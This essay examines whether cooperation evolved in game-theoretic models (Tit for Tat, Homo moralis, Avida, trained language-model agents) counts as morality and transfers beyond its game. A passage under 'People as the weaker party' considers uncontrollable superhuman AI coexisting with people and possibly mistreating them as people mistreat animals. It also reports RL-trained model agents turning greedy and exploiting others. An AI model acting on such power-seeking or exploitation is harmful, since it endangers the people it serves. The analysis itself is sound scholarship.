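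Even a small risk can therefore support generous help, provided the helper gives up little compared with what the recipient gains. Insurance works this way, and the same reasoning covers illness, accidents and old age. It doesn't cover anyone whose position the strong know they will never occupy. For example, adults without disabilities may become disabled, but they know they will never be someone disabled from birth or an animal such as a pig.

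Philosophers can stipulate that people do not know their own risk of disability. Lister describes a proposal by Samuel Freeman to supplement Rawls's theory with Ronald Dworkin's idea of hypothetical insurance. The help people receive would depend on how much cover people would buy without knowing their own risk. Evolution has no equivalent, because players reproduce according to how well they do in the positions they actually have.

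Someone must also decide which positions the choosers might turn out to occupy. Richards included people with severe mental disabilities but excluded animals, arguing that being human is not a matter of luck the way nationality is. Barry was unconvinced. He argued that if it makes sense to say he might have been a slave girl at the court of Rameses II, it makes just as much sense to say he might have been a corgi at the court of Elizabeth II.

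Barry didn't think people needed to imagine themselves as animals. Once they admit that bears suffer when dogs attack them for sport, they have a reason to condemn bear-baiting, and imagining themselves as bears doesn't strengthen that reason.

### Helpers who expect nothing back

All these arrangements are meant to give the strong something in return. Some agents might instead help anyone who needs it. Jonathan Quong, whose reply to the disability objection Lister also discusses, appealed to a natural duty to aid people in distress. A state could enforce this duty when fulfilling it takes many people's efforts.

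Without enforcement, such helpers have an evolutionary disadvantage. Suppose a tenth of each player's encounters are with vulnerable players, and everyone reciprocates with able players but only the helpers help the vulnerable. With b at 3 and c at 1, helpers average 1.7 points a round, while pure reciprocators average 1.8. If helpers start as half the population, replicator dynamics reduce them to less than 1 per cent in about eighty generations.

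Helpers who also give to those who could reciprocate but refuse do even worse, and Danielson's reciprocal cooperators exploited such helpers. The universal helpers in Zhou and colleagues' society often survived, but they could stop working with anyone who had exploited them. For unconditional helpers to last, a model has to add something that offsets their losses, such as kinship or competition between groups. Even then, their resources limit how many people they can help.

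### People as the weaker party

Some writers have applied the argument to future AI systems that are much more capable than people. *Morality as Cooperation Part III* concludes an essay that assumes people will not be able to fully control such systems, and looks instead for a stable way for people and AI to cooperate, much as people with different aims do in a society. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* considers mutualism, in which each side provides something the other values, as one way people and AI could coexist without catastrophe.

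By the condition derived earlier, mutualism would require people to keep providing something that AI systems could not take by force or produce more efficiently themselves. Critics doubt that agents with vastly different abilities can enforce anything against each other, and point out that people can mistreat animals without consequences and usually do. Pets are the main exception, but their comfortable lives depend entirely on their owners. If AI systems needed one another's cooperation, they might refuse to deal with any system that harmed people. But as with Vanderschraaf's vulnerable people, a rule that ignored such harm could be just as stable, and the AI systems would give up less by following it.

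## Whether evolved cooperation counts as morality

Philosophers who agree on which strategies evolve in these games can still disagree about whether to call the result morality. Two Tit for Tat players in an iterated prisoner's dilemma illustrate most of the disagreement. Neither defects first, so they always cooperate. With Axelrod's payoffs and a 0.9 chance of another round after each one, each player expects to score 30 points.

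### The argument that Tit for Tat is morally neutral

Gauthier and Danielson regarded Tit for Tat as morally neutral. In their view, a moral agent refrains from doing something that would benefit it, which a Tit for Tat player in this match does not do. The table gives a player's expected total for each of two strategies.

| | Other plays Tit for Tat | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Tit for Tat** | 30 | 9 |
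| **You always defect** | 14 | 10 |

Over the whole match, Tit for Tat is the better reply to Tit for Tat, so the table no longer describes a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition changes the payoffs, much as the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political theory does by punishing people who break agreements. In both cases the players can remain as selfish as before. Gauthier's constrained maximizer, by contrast, cooperates in a single game, where there are no later rounds in which to recover the 2 points it gives up.

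This argument fits a player who works out that cooperating earns more points. It fits the evolved strategy, Tit for Tat, less well, because that strategy doesn't work anything out. If the chance of another round falls below 2/3, a selfish player facing Tit for Tat would earn more by alternating between defection and cooperation, and so would switch to that. The Tit for Tat player keeps cooperating and misses the extra points, although selection may later remove it. The payoffs determine which strategies survive, but they don't affect how Tit for Tat picks its moves. Tit for Tat probably has neither self-interest nor any restraint on it.

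Danielson also characterised morality by what it achieves. He argued that moral agents can solve social problems that amoral agents cannot, and that the obvious test is to build worlds containing such problems and see which agents do better. A program can pass this test without feelings or a character. Two Tit for Tat players solve a problem, since they earn 3 points a round instead of 1, but they don't meet Danielson's standard because an amoral agent can also solve it in the repeated game. Without the comparison to amoral agents, anything that solves the problem would count as moral, including Tit for Tat.

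### Morality as a set of solutions

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry accepts that consequence. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality consists of the inherited and invented solutions to the problems of cooperation that people regularly face. They use game theory to distinguish seven kinds of cooperation. One of them, social exchange, covers the prisoner's dilemma, and they name Tit for Tat as a strategy that deals with it. Social exchange includes trusting others, returning favours, taking revenge and forgiving people who make amends, and a Tit for Tat player does something like each of these. On this theory, cooperation can be moral even when it benefits the cooperator, because a solution to such a problem is supposed to benefit the people who adopt it.

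If the theory is right, people everywhere should approve of all seven kinds of behaviour. Curry and colleagues looked for counterexamples in anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, chosen to represent every region of the world. They read 3,460 paragraphs and found 962 judgments of these behaviours as good or bad, of which 961 were favourable.

| Behaviour | Favourable judgments | Societies, out of 60 |
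|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 218 | 54 |
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 |

The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, some of whom admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid. Seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

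These results are strong evidence against the view that any behaviour can be moral in one place and immoral in another, but weaker evidence for the theory itself. The coding rules made a favourable result easy to get, since a bare mention of "property rights" was enough to count. Fairness, which much of the research on bargaining games tries to explain, was found in only nine societies. The coders disagreed most about fairness, because one of them had counted every kind of sharing as fairness.

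A larger problem is that the survey covered only opinions about cooperation. It can show that people consider cooperation good, but not that everything they consider good or bad is a matter of cooperation. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people also care about the treatment of corpses and condemn sexual acts with no obvious connection to cooperation. Curry and colleagues answered that corpses can spread disease, that infidelity breaks an exchange between partners, and that a taboo on killing cows may mark group membership. Some of these explanations are plausible. But with seven kinds of cooperation to choose from, a theorist can nearly always find one that fits after the fact, so the explanations need to be tested separately.

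### Cartels and gangs

Cooperation can harm people outside the group that cooperates. A cartel, as Whelan (2013) describes it, is an arrangement among competitors to fix prices, rig bids, restrict output or divide up markets, and it is widely accepted that cartels harm consumers. Suppose that two firms each earn 3 points a round if both keep their prices high and 1 if both cut them, while a firm that undercuts the other earns 5 and leaves its rival with nothing. Tit for Tat is a good way to hold this cartel together. Each firm starts with a high price and then matches the other's last price. The firms' moves and scores are the same as those of the two players in the original example, and the scores don't include the losses of customers who pay the high prices.

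Curry and colleagues address this kind of case in a note about thieves who loyally help one another rob a bank. They predict that people will condemn cooperation only when it undermines a larger form of cooperation. The same principle explains why people may approve of an employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime.

The reply works if the victims lose more than the cooperators gain. The cartel raises the firms' combined income from 2 points a round to 6. If customers lose 6 points, the total for everyone falls by 2, and the firms have given up a larger cooperative gain for a smaller one. If customers lose only 3, the total rises by 1, and comparing totals no longer gives a reason to condemn the cartel. "Larger" could instead mean that more people take part, but then the theory needs a rule for whose participation counts, and reciprocity leaves out anyone with nothing to offer.

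The reply about bank robbers is also hard to reconcile with another part of the theory. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban objected that moral judgment often rejects the larger gain. Most people consider it wrong to kill one person to save five, for example. Curry and colleagues responded that morals work as conditional rules, not as open-ended calculations of the best result. That response is reasonable for killing, but the reply about bank robbers seems to require comparing results.

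Tit for Tat involves no comparison of either kind. It plays the same way in a cartel as among farmers who help with each other's harvests. If its cooperation is moral in one setting and immoral in the other, the difference depends on facts that don't affect its moves.

### Motives and reasons

In an example Immanuel Kant gave in 1785, a shopkeeper charges every customer the same price, even a child who could easily be cheated, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper's conduct agreed with duty but had no moral worth, since it didn't come from duty. A player who adopts Tit for Tat for its score is in the same position. Gauthier's constrained maximizer does little better by this standard, because the argument for becoming one is that constrained agents end up better off.

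Hodgson (2013), in *The Evolution of Morality and the End of Economic Man*, makes a similar complaint about evolutionary models in economics, which he thinks confuse morality with altruism or cooperation. Most people, he argues, refrain from murder because they believe it is wrong, and would do so even in a country that never punished it. He draws on the philosopher Richard Joyce, who identified seven marks of moral judgment and held that morality has most or all of them:

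- it expresses beliefs as well as attitudes such as contempt
- guilt helps to regulate conduct
- it goes beyond the interests of the people involved
- it implies that people can deserve things
- nobody can opt out of it
- it is more than a human convention
- it governs dealings between people and restrains selfishness.

Tit for Tat only copies the other player's last move, though its retaliation may look like a judgment about what that player deserves. Charles Darwin, whom Hodgson also quotes, described a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them. Tit for Tat keeps no record of its own actions. Contrite Tit for Tat comes slightly closer, because after defecting by mistake it cooperates even when the other player retaliates. This serves part of the function that guilt serves in people, though the strategy has no belief that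 it did anything wrong.

Gudmunsen (2023) defends a less demanding standard in the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, arguing that a moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons and must generally be responsible for what it does. Someone who helps another person out of concern is responding to a moral reason, while someone who gives the same help only to stop the other person's annoying requests is not. On this account, the agent doesn't have to be conscious or able to explain its reasons, so a person who cannot speak and who acts well out of sympathy can qualify. But the agent must respond to roughly as wide a range of moral reasons as a typical human does, although some philosophers would accept far fewer.

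A programmer could test a strategy against this standard by keeping its partner's moves the same and changing the reasons behind them. Suppose the partner defects in round five of three matches, once to gain 2 points, once because it is ill, and once because cooperating would have injured a bystander. Tit for Tat defects in round six of all three matches, although most people would treat the three cases differently.

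A longer string could have a separate reply for each case. But if selection for points shaped those replies, the strategy would excuse illness only where doing so had earned points, and an observer might not be able to distinguish this from concern until the payoffs changed. Gudmunsen also doubts that designed systems are usually autonomous enough to be responsible, and so looks to open-ended evolution.

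### Kitcher's account of how ethics began

The philosopher Philip Kitcher placed the beginning of ethics between simple cooperation and full moral judgment. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argued that our ancestors were already capable of altruism, which he defined as adjusting one's own desires to what another individual seems to want. But this altruism was limited and unreliable. Its failures caused conflict in small groups whose members depended on one another, and they had to spend a lot of time making peace. Ethics started when people began to control their behaviour with shared rules that repaired these failures. Fear of punishment may have been their main reason for obeying at first.

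The two Tit for Tat players have not reached this point. They have no altruism that could fail, because neither considers what the other wants. They also have no rule in Kitcher's sense, because a rule against taking more than one's share is useful to people who are tempted to take more and can stop themselves, and Tit for Tat cannot be tempted to depart from its program. Some of Niranjani and colleagues' language-model agents proposed rules for their group and voted on them. These agents look more like Kitcher's first ethicists, but their models had already learned about ethics from human writing.

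Giving ethics an original purpose also lets us criticise rules that don't serve it. Punishment can keep a painful ritual going indefinitely, as Boyd and Richerson's model implies, but a ritual that repairs no failure of altruism doesn't serve that purpose. The cartel is a less clear case. Its agreement stops the two firms from undercutting each other, which looks like a repair, but the firms are ignoring what their customers want, which looks like another failure. The earliest rules presumably dealt with failures inside one small band, so a theory that starts there needs a further argument for including outsiders.

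### Homo moralis

Most of the models described so far select strategies. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked what happens if evolution selects preferences instead, and individuals then choose whatever they prefer. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, describes the type that emerged from their mathematics, which they called *Homo moralis*. If π(x, y) is a player's payoff from playing x against y, *Homo moralis* ranks its options by

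(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

The first part is the payoff the player expects. The second is the payoff it would get if the other player did the same. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the player's degree of morality. At 0 the player considers only its own payoff, and at 1 it considers only what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

The next table applies the formula to one round of the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator, for instance, is worth (1 − κ) × 5 + κ × 1, because the defector earns 5 but would earn 1 if the other player defected too.

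| κ | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A player restricted to these two moves cooperates with a cooperator if κ is at least 1/2, and with a defector if κ is at least 1/3. At κ = 0.4 it defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, the reverse of reciprocity. At κ = 0.6 it cooperates with everyone, including a player it knows will defect. If players can also choose at random between the moves, a population of *Homo moralis* always cooperates only if κ is at least 2/3.

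In the simplified dilemma, a helper loses c in the actual game and the recipient gains b. If everyone helped, each player would gain b − c, so a player helps when κ × (b − c) is at least (1 − κ) × c. This reduces to κ ≥ c/b, which is Hamilton's rule with the degree of morality, κ, in place of relatedness.

An unconditional cooperator normally loses to defectors, so it may seem strange that such a preference could evolve. The explanation is assortative matching, the same tendency to meet one's own type that Skyrms used to explain equal splits. Let r be the probability that a rare mutant meets another mutant of the same type. If residents play y and the mutant plays x, the mutant's average payoff is

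(1 − r) × π(x, y) + r × π(x, x).

This is the *Homo moralis* formula with r in place of κ. Residents whose degree of morality equals r therefore already behave in the way that would earn a rare mutant the most, and any mutant that behaves differently earns less than they do.

Suppose r is 0.7 and all residents cooperate, earning 3 points each. A rare defector gets 5 points in 30 per cent of its meetings and 1 point in the rest, an average of 2.2, so it cannot spread. If r is 0.2, the defector averages 4.2 and invades. At r = 1/2, the relatedness of full siblings, the stable type cooperates two-thirds of the time. When matching is random, both r and the degree of morality are 0. The argument therefore depends on some source of assortment, such as families or limited migration.

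It also assumes that players cannot see one another's preferences. If they can, a preference may spread because of how others react to it. In an example of Alger's, two self-interested people fish in the same lake. Each makes an effort of 4 and earns 16. A spiteful person, who gives the other's payoff a negative weight, makes an effort of 4.52. The self-interested partner anticipates this and cuts back to 3.87, and the spiteful person earns about 16.02. Gauthier relied on people recognising one another's dispositions to make morality advantageous, but such recognition can also make spite advantageous.

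### Whether a preference supplies the right motive

*Homo moralis* answers part of the objection about motive. It can cooperate in a single round, without the future rewards that lead Gauthier and Danielson to consider Tit for Tat morally neutral. Alger argues that a strategy merely describes behaviour, while a preference guides people even in completely new situations and may involve reasoning or emotion. The reason a preference evolved can also differ from what the individual wants. Parents' love for their children presumably spread because it helped genes survive, but parents don't feed their children in order to spread genes. A preference for acting as everyone should act could likewise have spread because it helped genes survive, without itself being selfish.

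Still, an economist's preference is a ranking of options, and two people with the same ranking can have different motives. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, discusses players who consider only what would happen if everyone made the same choice, as *Homo moralis* does when κ is 1. One might cooperate because it seems wrong to make an exception of oneself, while another might believe that cooperating will somehow cause the other player to cooperate. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that such reasoning rests on magical thinking. Istrate replies that people do reason this way, and cites experiments in which they judged actions by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. This defends the model as a description of how people reason but doesn't establish their motives.

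The resemblance to Kant is also loose. Kant asked whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle, whereas the formula calculates how many points the player would get if everyone did. Kant also thought a duty holds however large the temptation to break it, but *Homo moralis* defects if the temptation is large enough. With κ at 0.7 and the usual payoffs, it cooperates with a cooperator. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 points to 9, defecting is worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 3 for cooperating, so it defects.

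*Homo moralis* is also not motivated by concern for the other player, which was Gudmunsen's example of a moral reason. The stag hunt shows the difference. Each of two hunters can catch a hare alone, worth 1 point, or try for a stag, worth 3 points each if both try and nothing to a hunter who tries alone. If the other hunter is going after a hare, an altruist has no reason to try for the stag, because that would help nobody. *Homo moralis* with κ at 1/2 values the hare at 1 and the stag at 1.5, so it goes after the stag alone.

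The cartel example is a problem here too. Two firms with a high degree of morality will fix prices without any threat of retaliation, because each earns more if both keep prices high than if both cut them. The formula includes only the players, so "everyone" means the two firms and excludes their customers.

It also assumes that the players have the same options and that acting alike is a good idea, which isn't always true. In a puzzle that Istrate takes from Douglas Hofstadter, twenty people can each enter a draw, and an entrant wins a prize only if nobody else enters, so nobody wins if all of them enter or none do. If everyone follows the same rule, the best one is to enter with a probability of 1/20, which still leaves a 62 per cent chance that nobody wins. Taking turns would be better, but it requires people to do different things.

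### Explanation, justification and moral agency

Some of the disagreement about evolved cooperation comes from treating three questions as one: whether evolution explains moral behaviour, whether it justifies that behaviour, and whether the evolved agent is itself moral.

The simulations are most relevant to explaining morality. They show that selection can produce reciprocity, and the survey of 60 societies shows that people widely approve of it. Neither shows that human reciprocity arose by selection, since learning or deliberate agreement could produce similar behaviour. Joyce's marks add guilt and a sense of desert to what needs explaining, and a model that produces cooperation without them leaves out much of what people mean by morality.

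Curry and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, and 90 of 168 regarded vengeance by a victim's relatives as legitimate. The success of retaliatory strategies in tournaments may help explain why such customs last, but it doesn't justify them. Someone deciding whether to avenge a cousin still has to ask whether it would be right.

Curry (2004), in *Morality as Natural History*, presents his evolutionary theory as an account of what moral values are, not as a way of deriving how people ought to live from biology. He claims only that good goals happen to be natural, and he uses the common good to tell moral goals from other natural ones. That standard would exclude the gang and the cartel, but it comes from Hume's moral philosophy, not from the payoffs. Gauthier did want to justify morality, but his justification rests on what rational people would have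 reason to accept, and it would be no stronger if constrained maximizers also won every simulation.

Whether an agent is moral depends on how it makes its choices. A program could make the same moves as a just person, and so do nothing wrong, without being able to respond to moral reasons. An agent that does respond to them could have evolved under selection for something else, and could still act badly, as people do. By Kant's, Joyce's or Gudmunsen's standard, the two Tit for Tat players are not moral agents, even if their cooperation harms nobody and evolution fully explains it. The difference also matters in practice. Someone who keeps promises because they are promises has a reason to keep a kind of promise they have never made before, whereas Tit for Tat only specifies replies to the two moves in its game.

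## Whether evolved cooperation survives outside its game

Evolved behaviour transfers if it persists in settings other than the one in which it evolved. The new setting may be the same game with new opponents, a different game, or a world where nobody has listed the possible moves or payoffs. In each case, a strategy may keep its high score by exploiting strangers rather than cooperating, or keep cooperating where this no longer helps anyone.

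### New opponents in the same game

Strategies that evolve by playing one another may never adapt to strategies from outside their population. Darwen and Yao (1995), in *On evolving robust strategies for iterated prisoner's dilemma*, evolved populations this way and found, as Axelrod had, that cooperation nearly always took over. Most populations had converged by about generation 250. But some consisted of naive cooperators, and when a defecting strategy appeared, it exploited them and the average score fell sharply. Scores recovered once less naive cooperators emerged and did well against the exploiter.

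Darwen and Yao then made every member of the population also play a strong strategy that did not evolve. The resulting strategies did better against the opponents they had trained with and, more importantly, against opponents they had never played.

A calculation shows how one extra opponent can have this effect. Suppose a population of twenty contains only Tit for Tat players and unconditional cooperators. They all score 453 points in each 151-round match against one another, so selection cannot favour the retaliators. Now add a fixed opponent that defects once, cooperates once, and then defects for the rest of the match unless the other player has retaliated. Tit for Tat scores 452 points against it and an unconditional cooperator scores 3. Over all twenty matches, Tit for Tat averages about 453 points and the unconditional cooperator 430.5. Selection now favours retaliation in every generation,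 and retaliation also helps against other exploiters. The permanent defectors that Hourigan and Eck added to their populations also gave retaliators this constant advantage.

In *Generalization and Diversity in Co-evolutionary Learning*, Chong, Tiňo and Yao tested several ways of keeping a population varied, which might have given the same protection without anyone having to choose the extra opponent. One method gives more credit for unusual victories, so beating an opponent that ten members of the population can beat is worth a tenth of a point, while beating one that nobody else can beat is worth a full point. Greater variety did not necessarily produce strategies that did better against unfamiliar opponents, but it could help when they combined specialists into an ensemble, which picks one of its members for each match, provided that the ensemble picked the right specialist often enough.

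These tests measure success, not cooperation. If success means outscoring the opponent within a match, permanent defection transfers perfectly, because no opponent can outscore a permanent defector, and Tit for Tat fails completely. Average scores are fairer to cooperators, but Glynatsi and colleagues found that they depend on noise and on who else is playing.

Language models can be naive cooperators too. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested several models in three two-player games, including an iterated prisoner's dilemma with the moves relabelled A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns from its own rewards, consistently made the models greedy. The greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model without this training that cooperated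 too readily at low reasoning effort.

Piche and colleagues got better results with a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training strengthens an action if it earned the agent more than expected, and this surplus is the action's "advantage". Advantage Alignment builds reciprocity into the training rule by adding a term that multiplies the other player's advantage by a weighted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages. This term strengthens actions that help the other player if the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the other player if the agent has been doing badly.

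The resulting agents cooperated with one another and punished greedy players. They were also robust when Piche and colleagues froze one of them and trained a new agent against it. During training, the original agents had played against both current and stored earlier versions of themselves, which is another way to keep a population from adapting only to its latest members. The method requires access to every agent's rewards during training, which a developer would rarely have for a competitor's agents.

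### Different games

A new game can pose the same problem as an old one, but in a form that an evolved strategy cannot take as input. In another of Piche and colleagues' games, two players divide hats, books and balls. If their claims to an item exceed the supply, each receives a share in proportion to its claim. Suppose there are ten hats, ten books and no balls. You value each hat at 10 points and each book at 1, while the other player values each hat at 1 and each book at 10. The table gives your points first.

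| | Other claims only books | Other claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| **You claim only hats** | 100, 100 | 50, 105 |
| **You claim everything** | 105, 50 | 55, 55 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because 105 > 100 > 55 > 50. Tit for Tat cannot play it until someone decides which claims count as cooperation, since its rule doesn't cover a claim for six hats. A language model can read the rules of both games, so researchers can train it on one and test it on the other.

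Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. This differs from evolution because a single model adjusts to rewards and there is no reproducing population. The models received explicit moral rewards instead of human ratings of their answers. A deontological (duty-based) reward penalised defecting against a player who had just cooperated, and a utilitarian reward equalled the two players' combined points. Moral rewards could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training.

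In tests on four other games with two moves, the norm against defecting on cooperators carried over. The utilitarian model, however, cooperated even where defecting would have produced a higher combined score. It may have learned always to cooperate rather than to maximise the combined score, because both strategies earned the same reward in training. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating raises the combined score from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the other player defects.

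The deontological norm may have transferred because it ignores payoffs. It would also persist in a game where both players did better by defecting, leaving two cooperators worse off. Tennant and colleagues found that swapping the labels of the two moves changed the models' behaviour, so part of what the models had learned depended on the labels.

*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the tests did not prove that the models had generalised, because the test games were too similar to the training game and the training was too long. It also criticises training that targets only the chosen move, because this makes it harder to tell how a model reached its decision.

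In 2026, *Pedagogical Games* reported that training a language model only on numerical games, with no moral language, reduced its harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in interactive environments with unrelated content. This worked with iterated public goods games but not with pairwise reciprocity games, and only when the games' complexity suited the model's ability.

This is the strongest evidence here that moral training in a game can affect behaviour outside it, though 35 per cent is the best result, not the average. It also suggests that the iterated prisoner's dilemma is a poor game for such training. This may be because a player can do well in a pairwise game by following a short rule about the partner's last move, whereas a contribution to a public good affects several people at once, including some who may have given nothing.

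Training on other games can also make agents do worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) trained agents on a series of increasingly complex games, and the agents then earned 27.4 per cent less in an iterated public goods game with punishment. In a separate experiment, letting agents send a one-word message raised cooperation in a four-player stag hunt from zero to 48.3 per cent. They concluded that the effect of such a curriculum depends heavily on its design and that communication is a more robust way to get agents to coordinate.

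### Unfamiliar partners in simulated communities

Researchers have built evaluations in which both the situation and the other players are new. Melting Pot tests agents trained by reinforcement learning this way. Concordia, its successor for language models, uses situations described in text. Agents say what they are trying to do, and a program called the Game Master determines what happens.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report the results of a 2024 contest with 25 teams. Its five settings were:

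- friends choosing a pub
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike
- villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- reality-show contestants playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

Teams developed their agents on public versions of these settings. The organisers then tested the agents on fourteen new versions with unfamiliar partners. In "resident" tests, copies of the agent formed the majority, and the organisers could see whether their cooperation withstood a few outsiders. These tests resemble a test of evolutionary stability. In "visitor" tests, a single agent joined a group with established habits, to measure how well it adapted.

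The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than the contest's baseline, which Smith and colleagues call the rational agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade, while the worst were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

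Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during development, so the agents may have adapted narrowly to the public scenarios, much as Axelrod's exploitative strategies adapted to eight opponents.

The scores are weak evidence about current models because every team had to use Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model that sometimes failed to produce relevant answers, and could change only the code around it. The contest is more useful as an example of how to test transfer. However, its world is not fully open, because the designers had decided in advance which behaviour counted as cooperative.

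### Avida's digital organisms

Avida, a simulation platform at Michigan State University, comes closer to biological evolution. According to Gudmunsen, its organisms are small programs on a grid. Each executes the instructions in its genome, which determine how it moves, feeds, competes and reproduces. Mutations add or delete instructions.

These organisms can evolve abilities that nobody programmed into them. In one experiment, they evolved to compute a complex logical function by combining simpler abilities, some of which made them less competitive until the last part was in place. Axelrod's exploiters faced a similar obstacle, because opening with defection helped them only in combination with several other genes.

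In 2011, Jeff Clune and colleagues used Avida to study altruism towards kin. They added a possible mutation that made an organism help others with similar genomes at a cost to itself. Organisms with this mutation reproduced more than those that never helped and those that helped everyone.

Hamilton's rule predicts this result. Suppose helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit and raises the recipient's by 4, and the instruction to help is rare in the population. If an agent helps all its neighbours and 10 per cent of them carry the instruction, carriers gain an average of only 0.4 units per act, less than the helper loses. If agents compare genomes to choose whom to help, and 80 per cent of recipients carry the instruction, carriers gain an average of 3.2 units per act and the instruction can spread.

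The experiment shows that kin selection works among organisms that have to survive and reproduce, not only in a payoff formula. But Clune and colleagues had included helping among the possible mutations, so it did not arise from scratch. The organisms also had no way to help outside Avida.

### Simulations and real cases of cooperation

Arnold argues in *Explaining Altruism* that simulations of evolved cooperation have rarely explained cooperation among real animals and people, though they might do so even if the evolved strategies cannot work outside them. Writing more than twenty years after Axelrod's 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Arnold ran simulations of the same type and compared them with research in biology and the social sciences. He found that hardly any of the vast number of published simulations had been successfully applied in empirical research.

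The gap between the models and the study of animals exists partly because different people do each, but Arnold did not think this could explain why it had lasted so long. He mainly attributed it to researchers not understanding when a simulation explains anything. Axelrod's model was easy to copy, so others changed a detail, got a new result and published it. Arnold wanted criteria to separate simulations that observation can confirm or refute from those that it cannot.

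Among other cases, he examined in depth whether small fish called sticklebacks play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Such a question can be hard to answer. Suppose a biologist establishes that three of the payoffs match Axelrod's, but can say only that the temptation to defect is worth between 4 and 5.5. By the formulas given earlier, the minimum chance of another round that Tit for Tat needs could be anywhere from 1/3 to 5/6. If the observed rate of repeated meetings fell within that range, the biologist couldn't tell whether Tit for Tat would succeed. In practice, the biologist would have to estimate all four payoffs in terms of survival and offspring.

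Arnold also noted that verbal evolutionary stories are weak because it is often just as easy to explain why the opposite trait evolved. Simulations force researchers to state their assumptions, but they do not fully solve this problem, because a modeller can often get either cooperation or defection by choosing the updating rule or the set of strategies.

Defenders of these models usually say that they show what is possible. Arnold lists proofs of possibility as one proper use of simulations, alongside exploration, prediction and explanation. If someone claims that selection for individual success can never produce cooperation, a single simulation can refute the claim. This defence works well for Axelrod's early work but less well for later variations, since the same possibility doesn't need to be proved again. Simulations also show that theft, spite and harmful norms can evolve, so possibility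 alone cannot explain why a particular population cooperates.

Some later researchers have compared their models with people's behaviour, including Rand and colleagues for the ultimatum game and Efferson and colleagues in Papua New Guinea. These comparisons could have contradicted the models, but they don't establish that evolution produced the behaviour.

### Designers' control and moral autonomy

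Even if evolved cooperation transferred perfectly, Gudmunsen's requirement that moral agents be responsible for what they do would raise a different problem. Responsibility requires autonomy, and on this account an agent is not autonomous if another agent is the causal source of its actions.

By this standard, Avida's organisms are not autonomous. Their designers chose the environment, the possible mutations and the hypothesis, then tested it by letting the population settle into an equilibrium. Nobody wrote the final behaviour, but the designers' choices largely determined it. The argument applies equally to Axelrod's strings, and even more clearly to models trained with moral rewards.

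Many machine ethicists disagree. They see no relevant difference between a designed agent's history and a human's, and think both kinds of agent can be responsible. Gudmunsen answers that design does not always undermine autonomy, but does when the designer's actions have a stronger causal connection to the agent's behaviour than anything else. It is not obvious that this settles the matter, because an organism has no more control over natural selection than over a designer. Replacing the designer with natural selection removes an outside purpose but does not give the organism any more control.

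### Open-ended evolution

Gudmunsen's solution is artificial life that evolves without a set goal. The simulation would need two kinds of complexity:

- **Environmental complexity** keeps the population from settling into a permanent equilibrium. Land and sea, changing temperatures, or opportunities for both predators and plant-eaters would continually change which organisms do best.
- **Physical complexity** lets organisms develop parts that no programmer thought of. Instead of choosing from a list of instructions, they would evolve within a simplified physics about as detailed as the level of cells.

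The designers would also have to avoid steering the result. Gudmunsen suggests generating environments and simple organisms automatically and choosing among them at random. Selecting from 10,000 worlds those most likely to produce brains, for example, might already undermine the organisms' autonomy. The project would require enormous computing power and might not produce anything moral.

Gudmunsen is fairly confident that at least cooperation would survive outside its game. Insects, fish, mammals and even some bacteria cooperate, and Gudmunsen thinks game theory proves that cooperation is adaptive wherever evolution operates. The evidence from Earth is reasonable, but it comes from only one planet. The claim about game theory is too strong, because a population of defectors can also resist a lone reciprocator. Gudmunsen also accepts that organisms don't evolve to cooperate in artificial worlds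 where one can gain only at another's expense.

Even if evolved cooperation survived outside its game, it would be only a first step toward full moral agency. Gudmunsen distinguishes three types of capacity for responding to moral reasons. Biological capacities are instincts to help, like those of bees. Psychological capacities, which chimpanzees have, involve emotions and some representation of what others want. Conceptual capacities let humans think about goods and aims in general terms, and Gudmunsen considers them necessary for full moral agency. The first two types have evolved many times but the third only once, so an open-ended simulation might run indefinitely without producing it.

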